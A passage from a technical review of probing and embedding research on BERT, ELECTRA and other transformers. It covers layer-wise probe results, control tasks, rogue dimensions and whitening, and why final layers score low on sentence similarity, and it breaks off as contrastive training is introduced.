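| Semantic | swapped clauses around "and" or "but" | 53.9 | 78.7 (layer 9) | 74.9 |

The surface tasks peak early, but the syntactic and semantic tasks peak at overlapping depths. The three syntactic tasks peak at layers 6, 7 and 9, and the five semantic tasks at 6, 7, 9, 9 and 12. Jawahar and colleagues summarised these results as surface information at the bottom, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top, which separates syntax from semantics more sharply than the results do. Accuracy on tense barely changes from layer 5 upward. Only the replacement task peaks at the final layer, and its best score is just 15 points above guessing.

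The probing tasks in the semantic group also have little to do with sentence similarity. People rate "A man is playing a guitar" and "A man played a guitar" as close in meaning, so separating the two tenses sharply doesn't raise a layer's STS-B score and may lower it slightly.

Part of the rise through the lower layers comes from using the [CLS] vector to represent the whole sentence, as in the [CLS] results of Batra and colleagues. At layer 1, this vector contains so little information about the sentence that the probe for particular words reaches only 24.9%.

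The study also ran every test on an untrained BERT with random weights. The trained network did far better on most tasks, but the untrained one scored 21 points higher on sentence length at layer 12. Jawahar and colleagues suggest that training stores more complex information in place of such simple features.

Another of their experiments shows why some properties need depth. They trained a probe to predict whether a masked verb should be singular or plural, as in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the singular "cabinet" separates the plural subject from its verb. With no such misleading noun, the score rose from 90.9 at layer 1 to 95.7 at layer 8. With one, it rose from 40.4 at layer 1 to 75.7 at layer 8, then fell to 62.8 at layer 12. With three or four, the highest score was about 50, at layer 9.

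### The order of tasks in BERT-large

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used a different kind of probe. It receives the vectors of one or two stretches of text, such as a word or a phrase, and predicts a label for them: a part of speech, for example, or whether two expressions refer to the same person. Instead of training one probe per layer, they gave each probe a weighted sum of all layers and let it learn the weights $s_0, \dots, s_L$, which are positive and add up to 1. The centre of gravity of these weights,

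$$\bar{E}_s = \sum_{l=0}^{L} l\, s_l,$$

is the average layer the probe relies on.

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) tested BERT-large on eight tasks and found that information about parts of speech appeared earliest in the layers, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The "classical pipeline" is older language software that ran similar analyses in that order, as separate stages. BERT-base showed the same general order. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same sequence in a Dutch BERT and in multilingual BERT, though the multilingual model's most informative layers came earlier.

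A probe's centre of gravity, the average of the layers weighted by how much the probe uses each one, can fall near the middle even when the information is spread across the network. BERT-large has 25 sets of hidden states, counting layer 0, so a probe that weights them all equally has a centre of gravity of 12, the same as a probe that uses layer 12 alone. Tenney and colleagues therefore also measured how far the weights were from equal. The weights for syntactic tasks tended to concentrate on a few layers. Those for two of the semantic tasks, classifying relations between nouns and describing the participants in an event, were close to equal. They concluded that semantic information generally spreads across the whole network, which is a reason not to look for one layer that holds it.

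Their other measure adds layers one at a time from the bottom. If $\Delta_l$ is the improvement in the score when the probe gains access to layer $l$, the expected layer is

$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,\Delta_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} \Delta_l}.$$

For many tasks, most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7 of 24, but probes that could use any layer concentrated their learned weights in layers 9 to 20. Easy examples account for much of this difference. A probe using only layer 0 correctly tags 89% of parts of speech, and a few layers of context settle many of the harder cases. The higher layers help with the remaining cases, and the probes still give these layers more weight.

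Lower-level analysis also doesn't come before higher-level analysis in every sentence. A poster by Tenney and colleagues gives the example "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", where the entity probe's top-scoring label for "toronto" changes from place to organisation between layers 3 and 7. By then, the probe for semantic roles, which are a higher level of analysis, has already labelled "toronto" as the thing being "smoked".

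### Which layers transfer best

In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) trained linear probes on every layer of several models, using seventeen tasks that label words or pairs of words. They call a layer transferable if it does well across many tasks. The table shows results for the cased BERT models on six of the tasks.

| Task | Base, layer 0 | Base, best layer | Base, layer 12 | Large, best layer | Large, layer 24 |
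|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (web text) | 86.8 | 95.2 (layer 8) | 93.9 | 95.8 (layer 15) | 90.8 |
| Phrase boundaries and types | 69.9 | 92.6 (layer 7) | 89.4 | 93.6 (layer 14) | 83.3 |
| Names of people, places, organisations | 53.5 | 82.7 (layer 9) | 80.6 | 84.4 (layer 17) | 74.8 |
| Semantic tags for words | 82.3 | 93.7 (layer 6) | 92.3 | 93.8 (layer 13) | 88.3 |
| Meaning of prepositions | 54.8 | 87.9 (layer 8) | 84.7 | 90.1 (layer 16) | 78.7 |
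| Whether an event happened | 52.7 | 75.1 (layers 9 and 11) | 73.8 | 76.3 (layer 19) | 72.7 |

In BERT-base, the best layer for every task is between 6 and 11, never the final layer, and layer 8 is best on more tasks than any other layer. These results are the main basis for the rule that a transformer's middle layers are best, although layers at a relative depth of 0.5 to 0.9 are more accurately described as middle and upper layers. Semantic tasks again do not consistently peak at higher layers than syntactic ones, since semantic tagging peaks at layer 6 and part-of-speech tagging at layer 8.

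The probe and cosine results also differ on which model has the better final layer. On five of the six tasks in the table, the final layer of BERT-large cased scores at least three points below that of BERT-base cased. But on sentence similarity, Hosseini and colleagues found the large model's final layer about three points ahead.

Liu and colleagues suspected that, because the vectors have a fixed size, a layer specialised in the pretraining task has less room for other information. They could test this only on versions of ELMo, a 2018 language model whose training code was public. In those models, the layers that best predicted words did worse on the probing tasks.

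Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers and found that 58% of the results came from BERT and its variants. Earlier reviews they cite found much of the syntactic information in the middle layers. Graichen et al. caution that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information when it makes predictions, and only 19% of the studies they reviewed intervened on a model to test this.

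### Control tasks

A probe can score well by learning the task itself. For example, a part-of-speech classifier with enough weights and training examples could memorise that "dog" is a noun and "happy" an adjective, and would then need only vectors that let it recognise each word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the usual set of 45, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it occurred, and trained the same probe on these labels. No linguistic knowledge helps with random tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

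$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so its extra power helped mostly on the random tags. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags.

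Applying the control can also reverse the ranking of two layers. The next table gives the linear probe's results for both of ELMo's layers and for an untrained network that takes ELMo's word vectors as input.

| Vectors | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

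Judged by probe accuracy alone, layer 1 represents parts of speech slightly better than layer 2, and layer 2 hardly improves on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1 may score higher because it is closer to the input, so a probe can identify the word more easily and use it as a clue. The same may be true of BERT's lower layers. If so, correcting for it would move the best layers for linguistic tasks further up, away from the layers where cosine similarity works best.

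Selectivity is an imperfect measure because it assumes that the vectors contain nothing that helps with the random labels, but they do contain the identity of the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the probe is too powerful or that the layer makes words easy to recognise.

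Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), which probes newer generative models for word identity and inflection, reports selectivity as well as accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns random labels by position in the text, because position alone could have predicted the outcome it studies. A comparable control for a sentence-similarity probe would have to account for the words the two sentences share.

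### Why probes and cosines disagree

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Decodability* that a high probe score shows that information is available, but not how much it shapes the vector. In a speech model they tested, probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but these figures do not show which of the two takes up more of the vector. To measure that, they reversed the procedure and predicted the hidden states from a list of known properties, removing one property at a time and recording how much worse the prediction became.

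For cosine similarity, the share of the vector matters a great deal. Suppose that a sentence's meaning lies in certain directions, that everything else about the sentence lies in directions perpendicular to them, and that the meaning part accounts for a share $p$ of the squared length of both vectors. If $c_M$ is the cosine between the meaning parts of two sentences and $c_R$ the cosine between the remaining parts, then

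$$\cos(u,v) = p\,c_M + (1-p)\,c_R.$$

If $p = 0.05$, a perfect paraphrase in a different style ($c_M = 1$, $c_R = 0.3$) has a cosine of about 0.34, while an unrelated pair in the same style ($c_M = 0$, $c_R = 0.5$) has a cosine of about 0.48, so the unrelated pair wrongly ranks as more similar. If the share $p$ rose to 0.4, the cosines would be 0.58 and 0.30, and the paraphrase would rank higher. A layer can therefore contain all the information a probe needs and still give poor cosines if other features dominate its vectors.

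Two of the 2019 studies allow a rough check on real data, because both used the same collection of phrases labelled by type. Jawahar and colleagues grouped phrase vectors with a clustering algorithm, which compares whole vectors without using labels. The clusters matched the true types best at layer 1, where agreement was 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, and agreement fell to 0.19 at layer 12. Liu and colleagues trained linear probes, which scored 75.6 at layer 1, 92.6 at layer 7 and 89.4 at layer 12. The comparison is loose, since one study used uncased BERT and the other cased, and the probes also had to find where each phrase began and ended. Still, the best results shift from early to later layers when a probe is trained, as they do for whole sentences in BERT-base.

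### Syntax and meaning in DeepSeek-V3

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, tried to isolate the parts of a sentence vector that represent meaning and structure. Their main model was DeepSeek-V3, a generative model with 671 billion parameters, and they repeated the main experiments on the smaller Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b. They used other language models to generate about 2,100 English sentences of six to ten words. Each sentence had a paraphrase with a different structure and a "syntax twin" with the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning. For example, "We must carefully observe the rules" has the paraphrase "The rules must be followed with care" and the twin "We can barely see the stars".

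They did not compare the cosines of individual pairs. They took each sentence's nearest neighbour among the originals and checked how closely the corresponding paraphrases ranked as neighbours of each other, then did the same in the opposite direction. With $N$ sentences, and $r^A_{ij}$ and $r^B_{ij}$ the rank of sentence $j$ among the neighbours of sentence $i$ in the two sets, the measure is

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{1}{N^2}\left(\sum_{r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij} + \sum_{r^B_{ij}=1} r^A_{ij}\right).$$

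It is 0 for unrelated sets and close to 1 when the nearest neighbours coincide.

Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and it dropped clearly only at the last layer. Similarity between sentences with the same syntax stayed above 0.7 at every layer when the researchers concatenated the last six token vectors, and above 0.4 when they averaged them. Averaging discards word order, so it lowered similarity between sentences with the same syntax and raised it between paraphrases. Qwen2-7b behaved similarly. In Gemma3-12b, paraphrase similarity peaked much earlier and then fell to its lowest point, so not all generative models peak in the central layers.

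To isolate meaning, Acevedo and colleagues averaged the vectors of a sentence's translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. The translations share a meaning but differ in words and grammar, so most of the other information should cancel. For structure, they averaged English sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. They then removed from each sentence vector $x$ whatever lay along the average $t$:

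$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot t}{\lVert t \rVert^2}\, t$$

Removing the average representation of sentences that share a meaning sharply reduced the similarity between paraphrases, mostly in the central layers, but left the similarity between sentences with the same syntax largely intact. Removing the average representation of sentences that share a syntactic structure reduced both similarities, but it affected paraphrases less than removing the meaning average did.

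They also ran two simpler tests. In one, a linear probe had to name the sentence's part-of-speech sequence out of 96. In the other, they ranked all paraphrases by cosine and counted how often the right one was in the top three. These are the results for the best layer of DeepSeek-V3:

| Removed from the vector | Structure probe | Paraphrase in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Meaning average | 0.85 | 0.66 |
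| Structure average | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Another sentence's meaning average | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Another sequence's structure average | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Cosine similarity identified the right paraphrase more often without the structure component. The score also rose in Qwen2-7b, from 0.91 to 0.92, and in Gemma3-12b, from 0.55 to 0.64. This is expected from the cosine formula, because these paraphrases differ in structure, and removing structure leaves meaning as a larger share of the vector. However, the figures come from single runs, and the neighbour measure moved in the opposite direction. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that removing structure may also remove information that matters for meaning, such as each noun's position relative to the verb.

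After the researchers subtracted the mean of all sentence vectors, the two averages together accounted for at most about 40% of a sentence vector's squared length, even in the central layers. An average over six translations is an imperfect estimate of meaning, so the true share could be higher. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that cosine similarity reflects much besides meaning, even at the depth where meaning is most prominent.

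DeepSeek-V3's early layers did poorly on paraphrases, while BERT-base's early layers did best on similarity. The models differ in size, architecture and training, and the test sentences probably matter too. Acevedo and colleagues discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original, whereas counting shared words is enough to rank many pairs in the STS datasets correctly. Early layers' representations still resemble the input words, which helps on the STS pairs but not on these paraphrases.

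## Why the last layers of pretrained encoders score low

When researchers compare sentence vectors from frozen layers by cosine similarity, an encoder's final layer usually scores lower than an earlier layer or a small mixture of layers. One explanation is that the last layers adapt to the pretraining task, such as filling in hidden words, and lose information that a sentence embedding needs. Another is that the last layers still hold the sentence's meaning, but a few very large entries in each vector dominate the cosine. A third, which concerns the entropy of each layer's vectors, comes from work on large generative models. If the last layers have lost information, they should still score low after fine-tuning, but if the large entries are the problem, rescaling the vectors should fix the score.

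### What the training tasks require

In masked language modelling, BERT's main pretraining task, the training program selects 15% of the tokens at random. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) give the rest of the recipe in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*: 80% of the selected tokens become [MASK], 10% become a random token, and 10% stay as they are. The model then has to predict the original token from the final hidden state $h$ at that position. BERT's prediction head applies a small transformation $g$ to $h$ and compares the result with a stored vector $e_w$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary, adding a learned constant $b_w$:

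$$p(w) = \frac{\exp(g(h)\cdot e_w + b_w)}{\sum_{w'} \exp(g(h)\cdot e_{w'} + b_{w'})}$$

Pretraining optimizes each final hidden state so that the output head can predict one word from it. It does not directly optimize the average of those states to represent the sentence.

ELECTRA is pretrained on replaced-token detection. A small generator, which is a masked language model, fills the masked positions with plausible tokens, and a larger discriminator labels every token in the result as original or replaced. If the generator turns "The pilot landed the plane" into "The pilot flew the plane", the discriminator should label only "flew" as replaced. The discriminator's head computes only one number from each final hidden state, the probability that the token is a replacement, so the last layers can discard far more information than BERT's can.

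Carlsson and colleagues call this effect a task bias. They argue that layers close to the training objective adapt to it, and that adapting to a language modelling task does not help with sentence similarity. Their main evidence is that scores change across layers differently in BERT and ELECTRA. This suggests that the task matters but does not show what changes inside the layers.

### How word identity fades and returns

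Voita and colleagues looked inside. They trained six-layer transformers on translation, next-word prediction and masked language modelling, keeping the text, architecture and starting weights the same. They then measured how much a token's hidden state reveals about which token it is. For this they took five million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted the hidden states of each layer into 10,000 clusters, and computed the mutual information between the token $t$ and its cluster $c$:

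$$I = \sum_{t,c} p(t,c)\,\log\frac{p(t,c)}{p(t)\,p(c)}$$

The value is zero if the cluster says nothing about the token, and it grows as the cluster narrows down the candidates.

Information about the current token fell from layer to layer in the next-word model, but only a little in the translation model. In the masked language model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call the fall context encoding and the recovery token reconstruction. Where the training program had swapped in a random token, information about that token fell with depth while information about the original rose, so the upper layers must have inferred the original from its context.

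A second method gave nearly the same curve. For each of 100 words, the researchers checked whether a hidden state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word or to a similar one, as with "is", "are", "was" and "were". In the masked language model, the influence of a token's immediate neighbours peaked at layer 2, and the influence of its grammatical category declined in the higher layers. This helps explain the drop that probes of BERT find near the top. As the network returns to identifying words, each vector keeps less of the sentence's structure.

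Token reconstruction only partly explains BERT's similarity scores. If the final hidden states mostly identify words, their average resembles a list of the words in the sentence, which fits the finding that BERT-base's final layer beats random word vectors by only three points. But the first layers are also close to the input words and score best, so identifying words cannot be what lowers the score. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius also use token reconstruction to explain why the first and last layers combine well and why both have high clustering scores, but similarity scores do not recover in the last layers as clustering scores do. The models in the experiment were also half as deep as BERT-base and were trained on translation data, so the turning point in BERT may be at a different layer.

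### ELECTRA's two networks, cut at each layer

A stricter test of specialisation would compare networks that differ in little but their training task. ELECTRA comes close, since its generator and discriminator train together on the same text. In *Are ELECTRA's Sentence Embeddings Beyond Repair?*, Rep, Dukić and Šnajder (2024) tested every layer $l$ of each network. They removed the layers above $l$, averaged the token vectors from layer $l$, and fine-tuned the remaining network on the STS-B training pairs, using the cosine as the predicted similarity. They used five random seeds and ran BERT for comparison. The table gives Spearman correlations on the test set. The Korean, German and Spanish networks used machine translations of STS-B.

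| Network | Final layer | Higher-scoring earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 82.74 | none |
| ELECTRA generator, base | 82.57 | none |
| ELECTRA discriminator, small | 66.72 | 72.68 (layer 8) |
| ELECTRA discriminator, base | 66.82 | 78.14 (layer 9) |
| ELECTRA discriminator, large | 25.84 | 82.77 (layer 15 of 24) |
| Korean discriminator | 59.46 | 72.27 (layer 9) |
| German discriminator | 56.22 | 71.15 (layer 7) |
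| Spanish discriminator | 61.73 | 72.88 (layer 8) |

BERT and the generator, which both predict masked words, improve more or less steadily up to the last layer. The base discriminator improves up to layer 9, then loses 11.32 points over the last three layers. This result is stronger because those three layers add 21 million trainable weights, which should raise the score. The discriminator scores higher than BERT up to layer 7, so it is not weak throughout.

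The exact position of the best layer is less certain than the drop in score at the last layers. Layer 3 scored highest on the validation pairs, which a user would rely on to choose where to cut the model, and it scored 75.29 on the test set, 8.47 points above the final layer. The large discriminator scored 25.84, which is so low that its fine-tuning may have failed, so it is safer to rely on the other sizes.

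DeBERTaV3, which was also trained on replaced-token detection, scores lower in its last layers too. Cutting it at layer 7 gave the best result on the validation pairs and a test score of 81.98. In paraphrase detection, its F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) drops from 85.53 at layer 10 to 80.69 at the final layer. But replaced-token detection does not weaken the last layers on every sentence-pair task. On SICK's entailment task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, DeBERTaV3 improves in its last layers, while the ELECTRA generator falls from 71.87 to 65.66 at its final layer.

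Rep and colleagues also looked for signs of the drop before any fine-tuning, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures whether two networks arrange the same sentences in a similar way, even if their vectors differ in length or orientation. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold one network's vectors each, with a row per sentence and each column centred on zero. The common linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

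where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is 1 when the arrangements match up to rotation and scale, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Compared with BERT layer by layer, the discriminator and DeBERTaV3 diverge sharply in the last few layers, and the generator does not. Rep and colleagues describe such a fall in CKA as a necessary condition for the fall in similarity scores, though they tested only two families of models in detail. Because the divergence is already there in the pretrained weights, fine-tuning cannot have created it.

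To check whether the architecture was responsible, they fine-tuned copies of the networks with random starting weights. After layer 0, all the curves looked the same, which rules out the architecture and the tokenizers. They say this leaves the pretraining data, the pretraining method, the fine-tuning data and the training settings as possible causes. The data can hardly explain the gap between the generator and the discriminator, because both learned from the same text. The settings might explain some of it, because every network used the same learning rate, and a different one might suit the discriminator's last layers better.

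Another result suggests that the pretraining task lowers the last layers' scores. Before fine-tuning on STS-B, Rep and colleagues trained the discriminator further on masked language modelling, using sentences from two datasets made for inference tasks. The drop in the last layers shrank, and the score at the layer chosen on validation pairs rose from 75.29 to 79.90. BERT did not improve with the same extra training (82.74 before, 82.66 after), so the additional text alone seems unlikely to explain the discriminator's gain.

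The evidence for specialisation is good for models pretrained with replaced-token detection. For BERT, the same experiment is evidence against the strong form of the explanation, because its final layer is the best place to truncate the model after fine-tuning. The layer's low score when frozen must therefore be partly due to how cosine similarity compares the vectors.

### High cosines between unrelated words

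Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how far a layer's vectors point in similar directions. He defined the baseline for layer $l$ as the average cosine between the hidden states of randomly chosen words $x$ and $y$ from different sentences:

$$A_l = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\cos\big(h_x^{(l)}, h_y^{(l)}\big)\right]$$

$A_l$ is 0 if the vectors spread evenly over all directions, and closer to 1 the more anisotropic the layer is. Using sentences from the yearly STS competitions, he found values well above zero in nearly every layer of BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose until any two words had a cosine close to 1 at layer 12. BERT also became more anisotropic with depth, but its second-to-last layer was far more anisotropic than its last.

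Anisotropy is a popular explanation for poor sentence embeddings, but a high average cosine cannot lower a Spearman score by itself. Suppose every sentence vector consists of a shared part $c$ and an individual part perpendicular to it, $a$ for one sentence and $b$ for another, and suppose all individual parts have length $r$. Then

$$\cos(c+a,\,c+b) = \frac{\lVert c\rVert^2 + a\cdot b}{\lVert c\rVert^2 + r^2}.$$

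The cosine still increases with $a\cdot b$. If $\lVert c\rVert^2 = 99$ and $r = 1$, every cosine lies between 0.98 and 1, but the pairs stay in the same order as without the shared part. This is consistent with results for BERT-base. When Hosseini and colleagues averaged its last four layers, including the very anisotropic layer 11, the score stayed within two points of the final layer's.

### A few dominant dimensions

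The order of the pairs changes when the large component varies from sentence to sentence. Take three sentence vectors with three entries each:

$$s_1 = (10, 1, 0), \qquad s_2 = (10, 0, 1), \qquad s_3 = (3, 1, 0)$$

Suppose three sentences have the vectors $s_1 = (10,1,0)$, $s_2 = (10,0,1)$ and $s_3 = (3,1,0)$. The cosine between $s_1$ and $s_2$ is $100/101 = 0.990$, and between $s_1$ and $s_3$ it is $31/\sqrt{1010} = 0.975$, so $s_2$ counts as the closer match to $s_1$. Without the first entry, the vectors are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, and $s_1$ has a cosine of 0 with $s_2$ and 1 with $s_3$. If the second and third entries carry the meaning, the full cosine ranks the pairs in the wrong order. The error arises because the first entry is 10 in $s_1$ but 3 in $s_3$. If it were 10 in both, their full cosine would also be 1.

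Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed that something similar happens in real transformers. The cosine of two vectors is a sum with one term, $u_i v_i / (\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)$, for each dimension (entry), so they could measure how much each dimension contributes. They averaged these terms over 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens for every layer of the 12-layer, 768-dimension versions of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In each model, between one and five "rogue dimensions" dominated the later layers. In layer 11 of XLNet, a single dimension supplied 99.6% of the average cosine. The largest share in Word2vec, which like GloVe ignores context, was 3%.

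They tested whether these dimensions also affect which pairs look similar by removing the largest one, recomputing all the cosines and squaring the correlation between the old and new values. A result near 1 means that the other 767 dimensions produce much the same pattern of similarities, and a result near 0 means that the removed dimension largely determined which pairs looked similar. The table shows the results for selected layers of BERT.

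| BERT layer | Average cosine of random tokens | Share from the largest dimension | Agreement after removing it ($r^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.066 | 16% | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.154 | 54% | 0.894 |
| 3 | 0.234 | 79% | 0.514 |
| 6 | 0.382 | 79% | 0.343 |
| 9 | 0.380 | 74% | 0.219 |
| 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.046 |
| 12 | 0.370 | 69% | 0.213 |

The cosine depends on the whole vector in the first layers, where BERT-base also does best on sentence similarity. RoBERTa and XLNet fit this pattern too. In RoBERTa the agreement is 0.509 at layer 1 and 0.566 at layer 12, and its final layer is not among its worst. In XLNet the agreement falls from 1.000 to 0.028, and its final layer scores far below BERT's. Three models are too few to establish a rule, and these cosines compare individual tokens, whereas similarity benchmarks use averages over whole sentences.

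Stankevičius and Lukoševičius cite research that found none of English BERT's outlier dimensions in multilingual BERT, although its vectors are also anisotropic. On the English STS-B pairs, multilingual BERT's final layer scores almost nine points higher than that of BERT-base. This fits the idea that dominant dimensions lower the score and a high average cosine is harmless, though the two models differ in many other ways.

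Timkey and van Schijndel found that the rogue dimensions respond strongly to the first position in the input and to full stops. This could make the cosine similarity of mean-pooled embeddings depend partly on sentence length. If a dimension has the value $M$ on one token per sentence and about zero on the rest, its average over $n$ tokens is about $M/n$, which is four times as large for a five-token sentence as for a twenty-token one.

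The same dimensions can matter little for predicting words. When the researchers set them to zero in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the models' predictions hardly changed, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT. This is disputed, since Stankevičius and Lukoševičius also cite a study in which disabling outlier dimensions clearly worsened masked language modelling and performance on later tasks.

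### Standardising and whitening

If a few dimensions swamp the cosine, the simplest remedy is to put all of them on the same scale. Standardisation subtracts each dimension's mean $\mu_i$ over a collection of texts and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

For the three example vectors, it gives a cosine of 0 between $s_1$ and $s_3$ and −0.58 between $s_1$ and $s_2$, correctly ranking $s_1$ and $s_3$ as the more similar pair. A related method called all-but-the-top subtracts the mean and then removes the few directions in which the vectors vary most.

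Whitening goes further and also removes correlations between dimensions. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *WhiteningBERT*, describe it as follows. Let $m$ be the mean of the sentence vectors, and write their covariance matrix as $UDU^\top$, where the columns of $U$ are the directions of variation and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the variance along each. The whitened vector is

$$\hat{s} = (s - m)\,U D^{-1/2}.$$

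The new covariance is $D^{-1/2}U^\top(UDU^\top)UD^{-1/2} = I$, so every direction has a variance of 1 and none can dominate.

Whitening raises scores on similarity benchmarks substantially. Huang and colleagues averaged the vectors from layers 1 and 12 of BERT-base, and whitening them raised the STS-B score from 59.05 to 68.68. They also tested 24 models, combining the first and last layers of each, and whitening raised every model's average over seven datasets. LaBSE gained only 0.15 points, but it had already been trained to produce similar sentence vectors for translations. The other models' averages ranged from 29 to 64 before whitening and from 62 to 69 after it, so this linear transformation, which uses no labels, removed most of the difference between them.

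On SICK-R, however, scores fell for 15 of the 24 models. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026), a study of image encoders, suggests a reason for caution. It proves that after whitening, the $k$ strongest of $d$ directions hold exactly $k/d$ of the vectors' average squared length, whatever they held before. In CLIP, one of the encoders tested, the share held by the 95 strongest of 768 directions falls from about two thirds to 12%. Whitening stops a few directions from dominating, but it also amplifies hundreds of weak ones that may contain mostly noise.

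### Layer rankings before and after correction

The correction can explain why the last layers trail the first only if it raises the last layers' scores more than the first layers' scores. Huang and colleagues did not report whitened scores for single layers, so their results do not show whether it does.

Timkey and van Schijndel compared all layers before and after correction, using words instead of sentences. They averaged each word's hidden states over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences and compared the cosines with human ratings of 4,577 word pairs. Standardising each dimension improved the correlation in every layer except BERT's early ones. After such corrections, the later layers did as well as the middle ones or better. They concluded that the final layers still encode word meaning, but a few "rogue" dimensions obscure it. The choice of correction matters, however. Subtracting the mean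 did little for the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary a great deal, and all-but-the-top failed on the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2.

For whole sentences, the corrections that Stankevičius and Lukoševičius tried on BERT-base, including standardisation and whitening, raised the scores, but the first layers still scored highest. The word experiment may have turned out differently because it averaged each word's vector over hundreds of contexts, which removes most of what a particular sentence adds. A sentence embedding averages over only one or two dozen tokens, all from the same context.

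Results from random token vectors, which capture only shared words, also cast doubt on what the corrections show. The table gives average scores over eight similarity datasets.

| Correction | BERT, layers 1 and 12 | Random token vectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 50.3 |
| Standardisation | 65.1 | 55.6 |
| All-but-the-top (two directions) | 64.3 | 54.4 |
| Whitening | 64.7 | 63.2 |
| Whitening fitted on Wikipedia text | 63.1 | 64.3 |

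Whitening raises the random vectors by 13 points and BERT by about three. Random vectors have no rogue dimensions to correct, so their gain probably comes from how whitening treats common words. Tokens such as "the" occur in many sentences in varying proportions and so create directions of high variance, which whitening shrinks. This has much the same effect as giving common words less weight. The BERT results are consistent with this explanation. After Stankevičius and Lukoševičius had weighted tokens by their rarity, standardisation added only 0.6 points instead of 3.8. Part of the gain that looks like a repair of BERT's geometry therefore comes from reducing the weight of frequent words.

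The corrections also do not improve embeddings in general. Standardising BERT's vectors raised clustering accuracy by less than a point, and whitening them with statistics from the texts to be clustered cut it from 57.0 to 33.1. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) reports lower classification accuracy after whitening for every model and dataset tested, with losses of up to 11 points for Llama models on film reviews. *Just Rank* (2022) found large gains on similarity tasks but no clear benefit, or even harm, on other tasks. Whitening is reversible as long as every direction has some variance, so it does not add or remove information. It only changes which features most affect cosine similarity or are easiest for a classifier to use.

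### How much each explanation accounts for

In models trained on replaced-token detection, the last layers score low mostly because they specialise in that task. The last layers of ELECTRA's discriminator still score below earlier layers when fine-tuning can adjust every weight beneath them, and returning to masked language modelling narrows the gap. The geometry of the vectors may also lower the frozen discriminator's scores, but Rep and colleagues did not test rescaled vectors.

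Dominant dimensions lower BERT's similarity scores, but they don't explain why the first layers score higher than the last. Standardisation raises scores by about four points, some of which comes from discounting common words, and the first layers still score higher afterwards. The rest of the final layer's deficit probably comes from a milder form of specialisation. Its hidden states are used to predict individual words, and if that affects hundreds of ordinary dimensions, rescaling cannot undo it. The template experiments support this interpretation, since layer 12 becomes BERT's best layer for similarity when the word to be predicted depends on the meaning of the whole sentence.

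## How contrastive training moves the best layer

BERT's final layer scores low on sentence similarity partly because pretraining trains it to predict single words. Contrastive training instead trains it to compare sentences, by taking one final-layer vector per sentence and moving the vectors of matching sentences closer together and those of other sentences further apart. On STS-B, this raises the final-layer score of BERT-base from 47.29 to 76.32 without any labelled sentence pairs. The early layers, which score best before contrastive training, change much less, so the best layer moves towards the top of the network.

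### Two contrastive losses

In SimCSE, each training step uses a batch of $N$ sentences, and each sentence has a partner with a matching meaning. If $s_i$ is the final-layer vector of sentence $i$ and $s_i^+$ is its partner's vector, the loss for that sentence is

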